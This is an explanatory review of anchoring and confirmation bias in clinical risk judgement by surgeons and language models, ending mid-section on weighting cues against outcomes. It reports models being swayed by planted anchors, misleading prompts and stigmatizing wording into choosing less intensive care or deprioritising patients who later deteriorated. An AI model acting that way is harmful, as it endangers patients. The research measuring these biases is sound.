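# Anchoring and confirmation bias in language models' clinical reasoning, and whether structured prompting reduces them

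## What anchoring and confirmation bias mean in a judgement of surgical risk

Anchoring means adjusting too little from an early or salient piece of information. Confirmation bias means seeking or favouring evidence that fits a conclusion already held, and discounting the evidence against it. Psychologists described both as systematic errors in human judgement, and researchers now look for them in language models, which they are testing as judges of patient risk. Some researchers report that the models rely heavily on how major an operation is, or on how many other illnesses the patient has. Researchers disagree about whether this is bias or sound prediction, and about whether it helps to instruct a model to set out the evidence on both sides before it answers.

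In an invented example, a surgeon plans to remove the head of a 70-year-old man's pancreas because of a tumour. The operation is long and technically difficult. The man has two comorbidities, or illnesses besides the one being treated: type 2 diabetes and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. The rest of his record is reassuring. Tablets control his blood sugar, his breathing tests show only mild narrowing, his heart scan and kidney tests are normal, and he can climb two flights of stairs without stopping. In this example, 4 in 100 patients with exactly this record die within 30 days of the operation.

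A reader affected by anchoring might see the operation and the two diagnoses first, think of a risk near 15%, take in the good findings one by one, and come down only to 12%. A reader affected by confirmation bias decides early that the man is a poor candidate, then searches the record for old chest infections, treats a borderline blood result as a warning and ignores the stairs. A third reader writes "high risk, book intensive care" without opening the breathing tests. Doctors call this premature closure, which means settling on an answer before checking the available evidence. All three may put the same 12% in the notes, and nobody could tell from the figure alone which error produced it.

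The reader could be a surgeon, an anaesthetist or a language model. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes large language models as machine-learning models that learn from large amounts of text to understand, generate and manipulate language. The prompt is the text that a user gives the model, which here consists of the patient's record, a question about his risk, and any instructions on how to answer. A two-sided prompt, for instance, includes an instruction to list evidence for and against a conclusion before giving it. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. Most language models will write one on request. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further to work through a problem at length before answering.

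### Where one bias ends and the other begins

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman used the term anchoring for a pattern in how people estimate numbers. People start from an initial value and adjust it too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. In one demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. In another demonstration, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250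 among students who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw it written in ascending order, starting from 1.

Anchoring can lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a complex system, such as the human body, fails if any essential part fails. They noted that people who start from the small chance of each failure tend to underestimate the chance of at least one. If an operation has ten possible complications, each independent and with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18%. Someone who starts at 2% and adjusts only a little will estimate well below that.

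The facts at the top of a surgical record, such as "major pancreatic surgery", bear on the outcome and also suggest a conclusion, whereas a number on a wheel has no bearing on the United Nations. Martínez and Martínez (2026) discuss this difficulty in diagnosis in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*. They argue that anchoring affects how people first weigh information, while confirmation bias affects how they later search for and interpret evidence. Their paper is an opinion piece about a Spanish experiment in which a patient's own suggestion of a serious diagnosis swayed physicians. The experimenters attributed the effect to anchoring. Martínez and Martínez accept that the effect occurred but question whether it was anchoring. Because the suggestion named a disease, it may have given the physicians a hypothesis that they then tried to confirm.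 Nobody had recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand, so the results fit either explanation.

They propose a factorial experiment as a remedy. Some doctors would get a cue with no medical meaning ("you are the 47th patient today") and others a suggested diagnosis. Within each group, half would write down their own hypotheses before the cue and half after it. If the meaningless cue still shifts judgements, the shift is pure anchoring. Better evidence of confirmation bias comes from what doctors ask for next, for example if they order only tests that could support the suggested disease and none that could rule it out. A study that presents a complete written case and asks for a verdict cannot detect this biased search for information, because the judge has nothing left to request. The experimenter can observe only how the judge weighs and interprets the information provided.

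Martínez and Martínez add that an anchor can help. A true base rate, the frequency of the outcome among comparable patients, is a sensible starting point. If 5% of all patients who have this pancreatic operation at the man's hospital die within 30 days, a judge who starts at 5% and barely adjusts will still land close to the right answer of 4%. But people often fail to start from the base rate. Tversky and Kahneman told some participants that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Given an uninformative description of one member, both sets of participants put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%.

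Martínez and Martínez cite only a 2012 *Psychology Today* post for the claim that a base rate helps as an anchor. *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, a randomised trial with 779 surgeons, gives the claim firmer support, although it was not presented as a study of anchoring. All the surgeons judged the same four written cases, and about half also saw the figure from a risk calculator, a statistical tool that turns a patient's details into a predicted risk. For a patient with mesenteric ischaemia (a failing blood supply to the bowel), surgeons without the calculator put the risk of serious complications or death from an operation at 64.6% on average. Those who saw the calculator's figure of 25% put it at 43.7%. In a case of appendicitis, the averages were 24.4% without the calculator and 13.4% with it, against a calculated 5%. In these two cases, surgeons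 who saw the calculator's figure gave estimates closer to it, but still well above it. Whether they should have lowered their estimates further depends on how well the calculator fitted those patients.

### How clinicians judge surgical risk

A judgement of surgical risk is a forecast of an outcome, usually death within 30 days, a serious complication or admission to intensive care. Death is the most reliable of these for checking the forecast. Intensive care admission partly depends on the forecast, since a doctor who thinks a patient is high risk will book an intensive care bed.

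The most common summary of a patient's health is the ASA class, a grade defined by the American Society of Anesthesiologists. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Physical Status Classification* dates the first version to 1941. Class I patients are healthy, class II patients have mild systemic disease, and class III patients have severe systemic disease. In class IV the disease is a constant threat to life, and class V patients are dying and unlikely to survive without the operation. Class VI covers brain-dead organ donors. The grade began as a description of the patient, according to *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (2026), though clinicians often read it as a risk score.

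There is some reason to read it that way. Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, followed 22,631 patients who had inpatient surgery in Britain, Australia and New Zealand during one week in 2017. Of these, 317 died in hospital within 30 days, or 1.4%. Their counts give these rates by class:

| ASA class | Patients | Deaths within 30 days | Death rate |
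|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4,462 | 4 | 0.1% |
| II | 10,192 | 24 | 0.2% |
| III | 6,574 | 120 | 1.8% |
| IV | 1,337 | 131 | 9.8% |
| V | 66 | 38 | 57.6% |

The invented patient could be graded ASA II or III. The examples reproduced in *Impact of ASA score misclassification on NSQIP predicted mortality* put well-controlled diabetes and mild lung disease in class II and COPD in class III, and his COPD is mild. The choice matters because the death rate in class III is nearly eight times that in class II in the table above. Real clinicians also disagree about the grade. El youzouri, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the gap*, had surgeons and anaesthetists at one German hospital grade the same 684 patients independently. The surgeons put 31% of them in class III or above, and the anaesthetists put 53% there. Agreement between the two professions was 0.25 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance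 and 1 is perfect. Trainees made nine in ten of the surgeons' assessments, which may account for part of the gap. A judge who anchors on the ASA class is therefore anchoring on another person's opinion, which a colleague might not share.

Comorbidity scores are designed to remove opinion from the assessment. The Charlson index gives points to each illness on a fixed list and adds them up. The Elixhauser system sorts the diagnoses in a hospital record into about thirty groups. In *Reliability of the ASA Physical Status Classification System in Predicting Surgical Morbidity*, Li, Walco and colleagues (2021) used those groups as a more objective measure to compare with ASA class. But these fixed categories lose detail. Both systems have a single entry for chronic lung disease, so mild COPD counts as much as severe COPD. The scores also overlap with the ASA class, which already takes the same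 illnesses into account, so someone who raises a risk estimate for COPD, again for diabetes and again for "ASA III" is counting the same illnesses twice.

The other main factor in surgical risk is the operation itself. Most risk tools include surgical complexity, meaning how extensive, long and technically difficult the procedure is, usually as a grade. The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) uses six variables: ASA class, urgency, severity of the procedure, whether the type of surgery is high risk, cancer, and age over 65. In *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality*, it ranked 17,965 Swedish patients very well by their risk of dying within 30 days. Complexity and comorbidity therefore both belong in an estimate, and the dispute is over how much weight to give them.

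Wong and colleagues found similar death rates for minor procedures (1.6%), major ones (1.5%) and the most complex grade (1.9%). These raw rates do not settle how much the size of an operation matters, because surgeons choose whom to operate on, and a frail patient may have a minor procedure because a major one would be too dangerous. Death rates differed far more by urgency, at 0.3% after planned operations and 13.6% after immediate ones.

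### Discrimination and calibration

Two properties make a set of risk estimates good, and a set can have one without the other. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Suppose a judge estimates the risk of death for five patients, one of whom dies. The judge gave that patient a risk of 30% and the four survivors 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Pairing the patient who died with each survivor gives four pairs, and the judge ranked three of them correctly, so the discrimination is 0.75. Statisticians call this figure the c-statistic or, for yes-or-no outcomes, the AUROC. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

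Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. The five estimates average 21%, and one patient in five died, so on average the judge was about right. If every estimate were doubled, the order would stay the same and the discrimination would still be 0.75, but the average prediction would be 42%, about twice the actual death rate. Five patients are too few to test calibration properly, which takes hundreds or thousands.

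The difference matters for anchoring because a shared anchor can distort risk estimates without changing their ranking. Suppose two patients have true risks of 2% and 20%, and a judge starts both at 10% and moves only halfway to the true risk. The estimates are then 6% and 15%. Their order is correct, but the lower risk has been tripled and the higher one cut by a quarter. Bedford and colleagues describe this pattern, in which low predictions are too high and high predictions are too low, as a standard form of poor calibration. A study that reports only discrimination could miss it.

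Clinicians' forecasts can rank patients well by risk and still predict too many deaths. Before each operation, Wong and colleagues asked the clinical team to place the patient's risk of death in one of six bands, from under 1% to over 50%. Among the 17,845 patients whose teams relied on clinical judgement, the ASA class or both, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.89, about as good as SORT's, but the teams predicted more deaths than occurred. That could be overweighting, which means giving a cue (a single fact in the record) more influence than its relation to outcomes warrants. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that it could also reflect good care, because a team that expects trouble may act to prevent it. The three statistical tools they tested also overpredicted deaths in these patients.

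### Evidence of bias in surgeons

*Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies of surgeons and identified 38 different biases. Confirmation bias appeared in seven of the studies and anchoring in five. Anchoring was associated with treatment errors and severe complications in an analysis of 655 general surgery cases, and with deaths in another analysis of 736 cases. Confirmation bias was associated with management errors but not with severe harm. One analysis found no link between premature closure and severe harm, but in another it was the bias most often linked to management errors.

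These associations are weaker evidence than they look. Aylmore and colleagues rated only seven of the 21 studies as having a low risk of methodological bias, and about half of the 21 were surveys. In many of the studies, the researchers themselves decided that a case involved a cognitive bias, and no study examined what had caused it. The 655 cases had all ended in complications, so reviewers already knew that something had gone wrong when they labelled the surgeon's thinking. Martínez and Martínez cite an earlier study in which even specialists in diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained.

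Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight. In one from the review, orthopaedic surgeons worked through cases referred with a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers found confirmation bias in 26.3% of first diagnoses and 19.5% of final ones. But a wrong referral diagnosis could just as well act as an anchor, so the label "confirmation bias" is open to the same objection that Martínez and Martínez raised against the Spanish study.

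Interviews come closer to showing confirmation bias. For *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, Rosen, Bader and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 emergency surgeons in one American health system. Some described using a calculator after they had made up their minds, to persuade the patient or to validate their own estimate. One said a calculator can be used "if you want to stack the deck against surgery." Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is.

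The main opposing result comes from Whelehan, Conlon and Ridgway (2021), in *If in Doubt Don't Act Out!*. They sent written cases of high-stakes bile duct and gallbladder disease to surgeons through the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland, and 73 replied, half of them senior trainees. Some cases contained a "hook", an extra piece of clinically relevant information meant to trigger a particular bias. Neither the hooks for anchoring nor those for confirmation bias significantly changed the surgeons' decisions.

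With 73 respondents, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect, and most of the surgeons chose the cautious option, which left little room for the hooks to make anyone more cautious. The survey also measured decisions, and a surgeon's risk estimate can change a lot without changing the decision. In the calculator trial, the surgeons' estimates for mesenteric ischaemia differed by 21 percentage points between the two groups, yet across the four cases the average willingness to recommend an operation was 3.7 out of 5 in both. Even so, in *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), differences in how surgeons saw the risks and benefits of the same four cases explained 39% of the variation in whether they would operate.

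## The case that language models anchor as clinicians do

Language models learn medicine from text that people wrote. If clinicians tend to settle on a diagnosis early and interpret the rest of the case in light of it, their notes and case reports will show that habit, and a model trained on them may pick it up. Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*.

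Mahajan and colleagues describe several points at which bias can enter. The training text may cover some patients and patterns of illness far more often than others. Developers then tune and test the model against labels and measures that can reward agreement with prevailing clinical assumptions. Once the model is in use, a clinician may include a hunch in the prompt, and the interface may highlight information that matches the clinician's first impression. At that stage, a model could worsen clinicians' errors as well as copy them. In one experiment they cite, pathologists were more likely to keep a wrong estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample when a model's wrong recommendation agreed with it.

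The commentary contains no new data, so the claim that models anchor depends on experiments by other researchers. Its authors also think that models have strengths that could reduce bias, such as being able to take in a whole record at once.

### How experimenters plant an anchor and measure its effect

The facts of a case may justify a high estimate, so experimenters test for anchoring by writing two versions with the same medical facts and changing only something that should not affect the estimate. For the invented pancreatic patient, one version could open with the operation and the two diagnoses, and the other with the normal heart scan and the two flights of stairs. Or the versions could differ only in a suggested answer ("a colleague puts his risk at 10%" or "at 50%"), or in a label such as "frequent attender". If the estimates differ consistently, the medical facts cannot be the reason.

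Language models suit this design better than surgeons do, because a surgeon might recognise the second version of a case, while a model that starts a fresh conversation has no record of the first. The experimenter can also repeat each version a hundred times to separate the effect of the anchor from random variation in the model's answers. Some researchers instead look for bias in the reasoning trace, as Riaz (2025) did with GPT-4 and cancer notes, but only an experiment that changes a cue can show that the cue changed the answer.

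When the anchors are numbers, researchers can use the anchoring index, a measure that goes back to the psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman in 1995:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

If a model's median estimate for the pancreatic patient is 18% after the colleague's figure of 10% and 30% after the colleague's figure of 50%, the estimates differ by 12 points and the anchors by 40, so the index is 12/40, or 0.30. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. The index does not measure accuracy. The patient's true risk is 4%, so both estimates are far too high. A model that answered 24% every time would also be far too high, but its index would be 0.

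Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, applied the index to eleven models, using 60 questions from outside medicine. A model first said whether, for example, the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then gave its own figure. In 40 further questions, the researchers mentioned the number on which a slot machine had stopped before they asked, say, what a pelican weighs. They put each question to each model 100 times per condition, except that a limited budget allowed only 30 for Qwen3-235B on the comparison questions. People typically have an index of about 0.4 to 0.6. Six of the eleven models gave these results:

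| Model | Anchoring index | Questions with a clear effect, after a comparison | Questions with a clear effect, after an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

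GPT-4o and the two reasoning models scored below the human range. They also showed far fewer clear effects after an unrelated number than after a comparison, although the threshold for a clear effect differed between the two kinds of question. A comparison can reasonably count as a hint, since someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may know roughly how many it has. The unrelated number is therefore the purer test, and the best models did fairly well on it. The published index may also overstate the effect a little, because Huang, Bie and colleagues ignored its sign, so questions on which the answers moved away from the anchors also added to the average.

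### The order of the facts

Experimenters who use clinical cases usually count how often the answer changes, because the answer is a diagnosis or an operation rather than a number. In an early experiment of this kind, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, Wang and Redelmeier tested GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro, which newer models have since replaced. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes the design. For each of ten well-known biases, Wang and Redelmeier wrote two versions of a short case with identical clinical facts. The models answered both versions in the role of 500 different clinicians, who varied in specialty, experience, gender and place of work.

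One case described a patient with COPD who was coughing up blood. GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, as a possible diagnosis in 100% of its answers when the case opened with the blood, but in 26% when the same information was reordered to open with the COPD. The 500 simulated clinicians were a single model given 500 sets of instructions, so these percentages measure how consistently GPT-4 answered and don't represent a population of independent judges.

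GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases, but its resemblance to clinicians was uneven. It recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of answers when the case gave the survival rate and in 12% when the case gave the death rate. This gap of 63 percentage points compares with 34 among physicians in earlier research. Yet GPT-4 made almost no errors on a problem about base rates, which clinicians often get wrong. Gemini-1.0-Pro was unaffected by the wording of the lung cancer case, and some of its biases ran in the opposite direction to people's. If models simply inherited clinicians' habits from human text, GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro should have shared more of these biases.

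Wang and Redelmeier did their work before most reasoning models existed. Developers first released those to the public in September 2024, according to *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*. A later study, *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, covered ten scenarios and compared reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google with 2,507 physicians. One model avoided six of the ten biases. Four biases persisted across the models:

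- judging a past decision by how it turned out
- assuming that whatever came before an event caused it
- letting an extra, inferior option change the choice between two others
- preferring one diagnosis that explains every symptom

Anchoring was not on that list. The model that avoided six biases also varied little in its recommendations. The researchers measured bias as the difference between a model's answers to two versions of a scenario, so a model that always gives the same answer will show no bias by this measure, even if the answer is bad. In all ten scenarios, the models' answers also differed significantly from those of the physicians, which counts against the idea that models judge as clinicians do, even where both are biased.

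### The chief complaint in emergency triage

Triage is the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. A nurse first asks for the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming, and then collects the history and vital signs. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models revise their judgement as the triage conversation goes on. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, two sizes of Gemma 4 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5, with extended reasoning switched off for the main results.

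The models read 425 conversations that a language model had written from hospital records and 50 that emergency clinicians had written. They graded each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again at four later points up to the end of the conversation. The score was a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

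The six models scored between 0.592 and 0.701 when given the complete written record. All of them scored lower on the simulated conversations, and their scores did not improve significantly with more turns. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the written records, but in the conversations it did worse at later points than after the first four turns.

Srirag and colleagues then altered the simulated conversations to find out what the models relied on. Deleting the four opening turns changed the scores by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first point and still affected them at every later point, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the opening turns to the end, the scores returned to normal once the models had read them. This suggests that the content of the complaint mattered more than its position, though order had some effect, since shuffling all the turns also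 changed the scores.

Relying heavily on the chief complaint is not necessarily a mistake, because the official triage rules also give it a large role. But a comparison with clinicians shows that the models could have used much more of the conversations. Three emergency clinicians and the six models judged the same 50 simulated conversations, choosing at each point whether to commit to a grade or wait. Most models committed a quarter or half of the way through the turns that followed the complaint, whereas the clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, and the best model, the larger Gemma 4, scored 0.295.

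The models could find the relevant facts in the later turns. When the researchers asked for warning signs there, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 per simulated conversation for the most urgent patients and 1.8 for the least urgent. But the models had trouble turning those facts into a grade. For the four open models, the researchers could calculate the probability that the model gave to the correct grade, which typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value from the first point to the last.

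That fall does not fit the definition of anchoring very well. A judge who adjusts too little still moves towards the right answer, but these models moved away from it. The format may also explain part of the fall. Even with the whole conversation, the models did worse than they had with the written record, so dialogue may be harder for them to grade.

### Suggested answers and labels

Other experimenters add something to the case instead of rearranging it. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, inserted biased statements into questions from the United States medical licensing examination. This reduced the accuracy of the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, by 10% to 26%. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* (2025) compared Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning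 versions on the same benchmark, with 1,273 cases, and found that reasoning did not consistently prevent the bias in either. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* (2026) reports that Dietrich and colleagues found misleading and authoritative prompts also reduced accuracy on radiology questions. Other researchers have simulated whole consultations in which patients press their own diagnosis on the model, as in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*.

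Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler suggestion in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases to test ChatGPT Health, a tool OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. Some versions of the cases included a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. In half of the cases, two neighbouring levels of urgency were both medically reasonable, and the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers with the remark (13.3%) and in 8 of 240 without it (3.3%). In the cases with a single correct answer, the remark had no significant effect.

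Ramaswamy and colleagues call this anchoring. But reassurance from relatives should push the answer towards less urgent care, and only 21 of the 40 shifts went that way, while the other 19 went towards more urgent care. The result looks more like instability in close cases than anchoring, since a small change to the text can change the answer in either direction when the case is close.

The effect of stigmatizing language has a clearer direction. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, which are often stigmatized. They kept the vital signs and test results the same and reworded up to 21 passages to express doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who was "insisting" on it. All nine models in the experiment, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and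 Gemini 3.0 Flash, tended to choose less intensive care after reading the stigmatizing version. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough to change decisions, and the effect grew as the researchers added more.

The experiment shows that wording changed the models' decisions, but it had no reference standard for which decisions were right, since its scale gave more points for more extensive care. The result also doesn't separate anchoring from confirmation bias. A phrase that casts doubt on a patient's pain suggests a conclusion, and the model may then have interpreted the rest of the case to fit it. Martínez and Martínez raised the same problem about physicians who are given a suggested diagnosis.

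In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information* (2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used a better reference standard: what later happened to real patients. According to the medical center's own account, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers took records from emergency departments at two American academic centres and paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open-source models which patient in each pair should get priority. With neutral records, all three performed well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

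The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). In up to 9.4% of comparisons, a history of frequent emergency visits switched the model's choice away from the patient who would deteriorate. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing phrases did more harm than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Details of race, language or insurance caused no consistent harm.

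These flips are errors when judged against what happened next, so they are better evidence of overweighting than a change in answer alone would be. The comparison between wordings is harder to interpret. One neutral phrase was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and its stigmatizing counterpart was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Heroin use on the day of arrival is medically relevant, so a model has reason to treat it differently from stable treatment.

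### Whether the models had seen the traps before

Psychologists have published many of these traps along with the answers people give, and models train on huge amounts of internet text. A model might therefore repeat a famous human error because its training text describes it. Memorisation can also hide a bias. GPT-4's good results on base rates could come partly from worked solutions in its training text, and a model that has memorised an exam answer should be harder to mislead. If the models that Schmidgall and colleagues tested had memorised some of the answers, the measured drop in accuracy may be smaller than it would be on unfamiliar questions.

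The obvious remedy is to test models on new material. Huang, Bie and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 draft new questions, which people then filtered, and they checked that the models did not already know the answers. One weakness is that DeepSeek-R1 was also among the eleven models they tested. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) replaced familiar questions and anchors with alternatives and still found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open-source models, though the size of the effects varied widely. Among the medical studies, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote new cases, Jarrett and colleagues used hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote 50 of the conversations for Srirag and colleagues.

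Models were also swayed by irrelevant or stigmatizing cues in much of this newer material, so memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation. But a new case can still resemble familiar ones. Teaching cases often include a relative who says not to worry, and a model could respond to this familiar element without having seen the specific case.

### Proposed mechanisms

Mahajan and colleagues attribute anchoring to the way a model produces text. It writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Once the model has written down a first diagnosis, that diagnosis can affect how it interprets later facts. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4's wrong initial diagnoses kept influencing its later reasoning until the experimenters had several copies of the model challenge one another.

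This could well explain why a model sticks to its own first idea, but it cannot explain the main triage result of Srirag and colleagues. At each point, they gave the model the conversation so far in a new prompt and asked only for a grade, so the model had no earlier answer of its own to build on. They did not test what caused the failure.

Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a related bias, availability, comes from how often a pattern appears in training text. Availability means relying on whatever comes to mind most easily. In their example, four commercial models all recommended outdated formulas that adjust kidney or lung function for race, presumably because older medical texts repeat those formulas so often. The same reasoning could apply to surgery, if "major pancreatic surgery" usually appears in print near reports of complications. The example is consistent with this explanation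 but doesn't test it. Testing it properly would mean training otherwise identical models on texts in which a pattern is common or rare, and comparing them.

Huang, Bie and colleagues tested more directly where an anchor acts inside a model, using ten questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they copied internal signals from one run into another to see which ones changed the answer. They found that the anchor mattered only before the middle layers, and concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect that happens while the model is still combining neighbouring words.

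Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, ran a larger test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions and placed a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of Xs. They then ran the control version while replacing most of the model's internal signals with those from the anchored version. If leaving a small set of connections untouched restores the control result, those connections carry the anchor's effect. Averaged over sets of different sizes, their best method recovered about 92% to 97% of the difference between the control and anchored results.

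Within each model, low and high anchors acted through largely the same connections. In Llama, these connections were mostly in the earlier layers, much as Huang, Bie and colleagues had found, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers.

Owusu and colleagues also compared each model before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Both models anchored even before tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the low number moved the average answer down by 11% of the range of options and the high number moved it up by 13%. After tuning, the shifts were 14% and 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were smaller, and tuning strengthened the effect of low anchors but weakened that of high ones. Anchoring thus arises in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, as one would expect from the inheritance argument. But this doesn't show whether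 the models copied a human habit or whether any system that learns to predict text from its context would be swayed by a stray number.

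## The case that weight on the operation and comorbidities is sound prediction

The operation and the patient's illnesses help to predict who will come to harm, unlike the number on a slot machine. A model that raises its risk estimate on reading "major pancreatic surgery" may be using the record well. Anyone who calls this a bias has to show that the model raises its estimate by more than patients' outcomes justify.

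### How well the operation predicts harm

MySurgeryRisk is a set of statistical models trained directly on patients' outcomes. Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026), in *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, built the latest versions from 508,097 hospital stays with major surgery at 14 health care institutions. The models used 99 variables, including age, diagnoses and blood tests, to predict four outcomes: admission to intensive care, mechanical ventilation, acute kidney injury and death in hospital. On 97,532 operations held back for testing, they ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95.

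Ren and colleagues measured how much each fact mattered using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual facts, and averaged the size of each fact's contribution across patients. The operation code ranked first for all four outcomes, and the clinician's specialty ranked second. The Charlson comorbidity index and fluid and electrolyte disorders also ranked high. Clotting disorders and heart failure were important for predicting deaths.

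Hospital routine could partly explain why the operation came first in predicting intensive care admission, since some operations lead to a planned stay there whatever the patient's condition. It cannot easily explain why the operation also came first in predicting death.

Which operation a patient has is a different cue from how complex it is, though. Ren and colleagues replaced each procedure code with a number based on how often earlier patients had the complication after that operation. The models therefore used each operation's own record, which can be bad even when the operation isn't large, for instance because frail patients often need it. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that death rates barely differed by grade of procedure. A language model has a much better reason to draw on the known record of pancreatic surgery than to react to the word "major".

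A predictor's high rank also doesn't show how much weight it deserves. When Ren and colleagues added the surgeon's identity, it became the top predictor of kidney injury and the second for almost all the other outcomes, yet the predictions barely improved. The surgeon's identity probably carries much of the same information as the specialty and the operation, so the models could shift weight among the three without losing accuracy. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that a display of influential facts describes how a model produced its prediction, but does not establish that changing one of those facts would change the patient's outcome.

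The MySurgeryRisk results also show why the words "high risk" are hard to score. At the chosen cut-off, the model for death flagged 91% of the patients who died, but only 4% of the patients it flagged died. The invented pancreatic patient has a 4% chance of death, so a doctor or a language model could reasonably call him high risk. The error in the earlier example was the estimate of 12%, and only a study that collects numerical estimates can detect such an error.

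### Comparing a cue's weight in estimates and in outcomes

Researchers can compare how much a cue shifts a model's estimates with how much it shifts the rate of actual outcomes. The model is using the cue soundly if the two shifts match, and overweighting it if the shift in its estimates is larger.

Suppose that complications occur in 20% of patients after major surgery and in 5% after minor surgery. A language model gives every patient in the major group an estimate of 38% and every patient in the minor group an estimate of 6%. To compare the shifts, an analyst first turns each risk into odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and then takes the natural logarithm:

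weight in outcomes = ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) − ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −1.386 + 2.944 = 1.56

weight in estimates = ln(0.38 ÷ 0.62) − ln(0.06 ÷ 0.94) = −0.490 + 2.752 = 2.26

The model gives the operation about 1.45 times the weight it should have (2.26 ÷ 1.56). Major surgery multiplies the real odds of a complication by 4.75, but the model behaves as if it multiplied them by 9.6.

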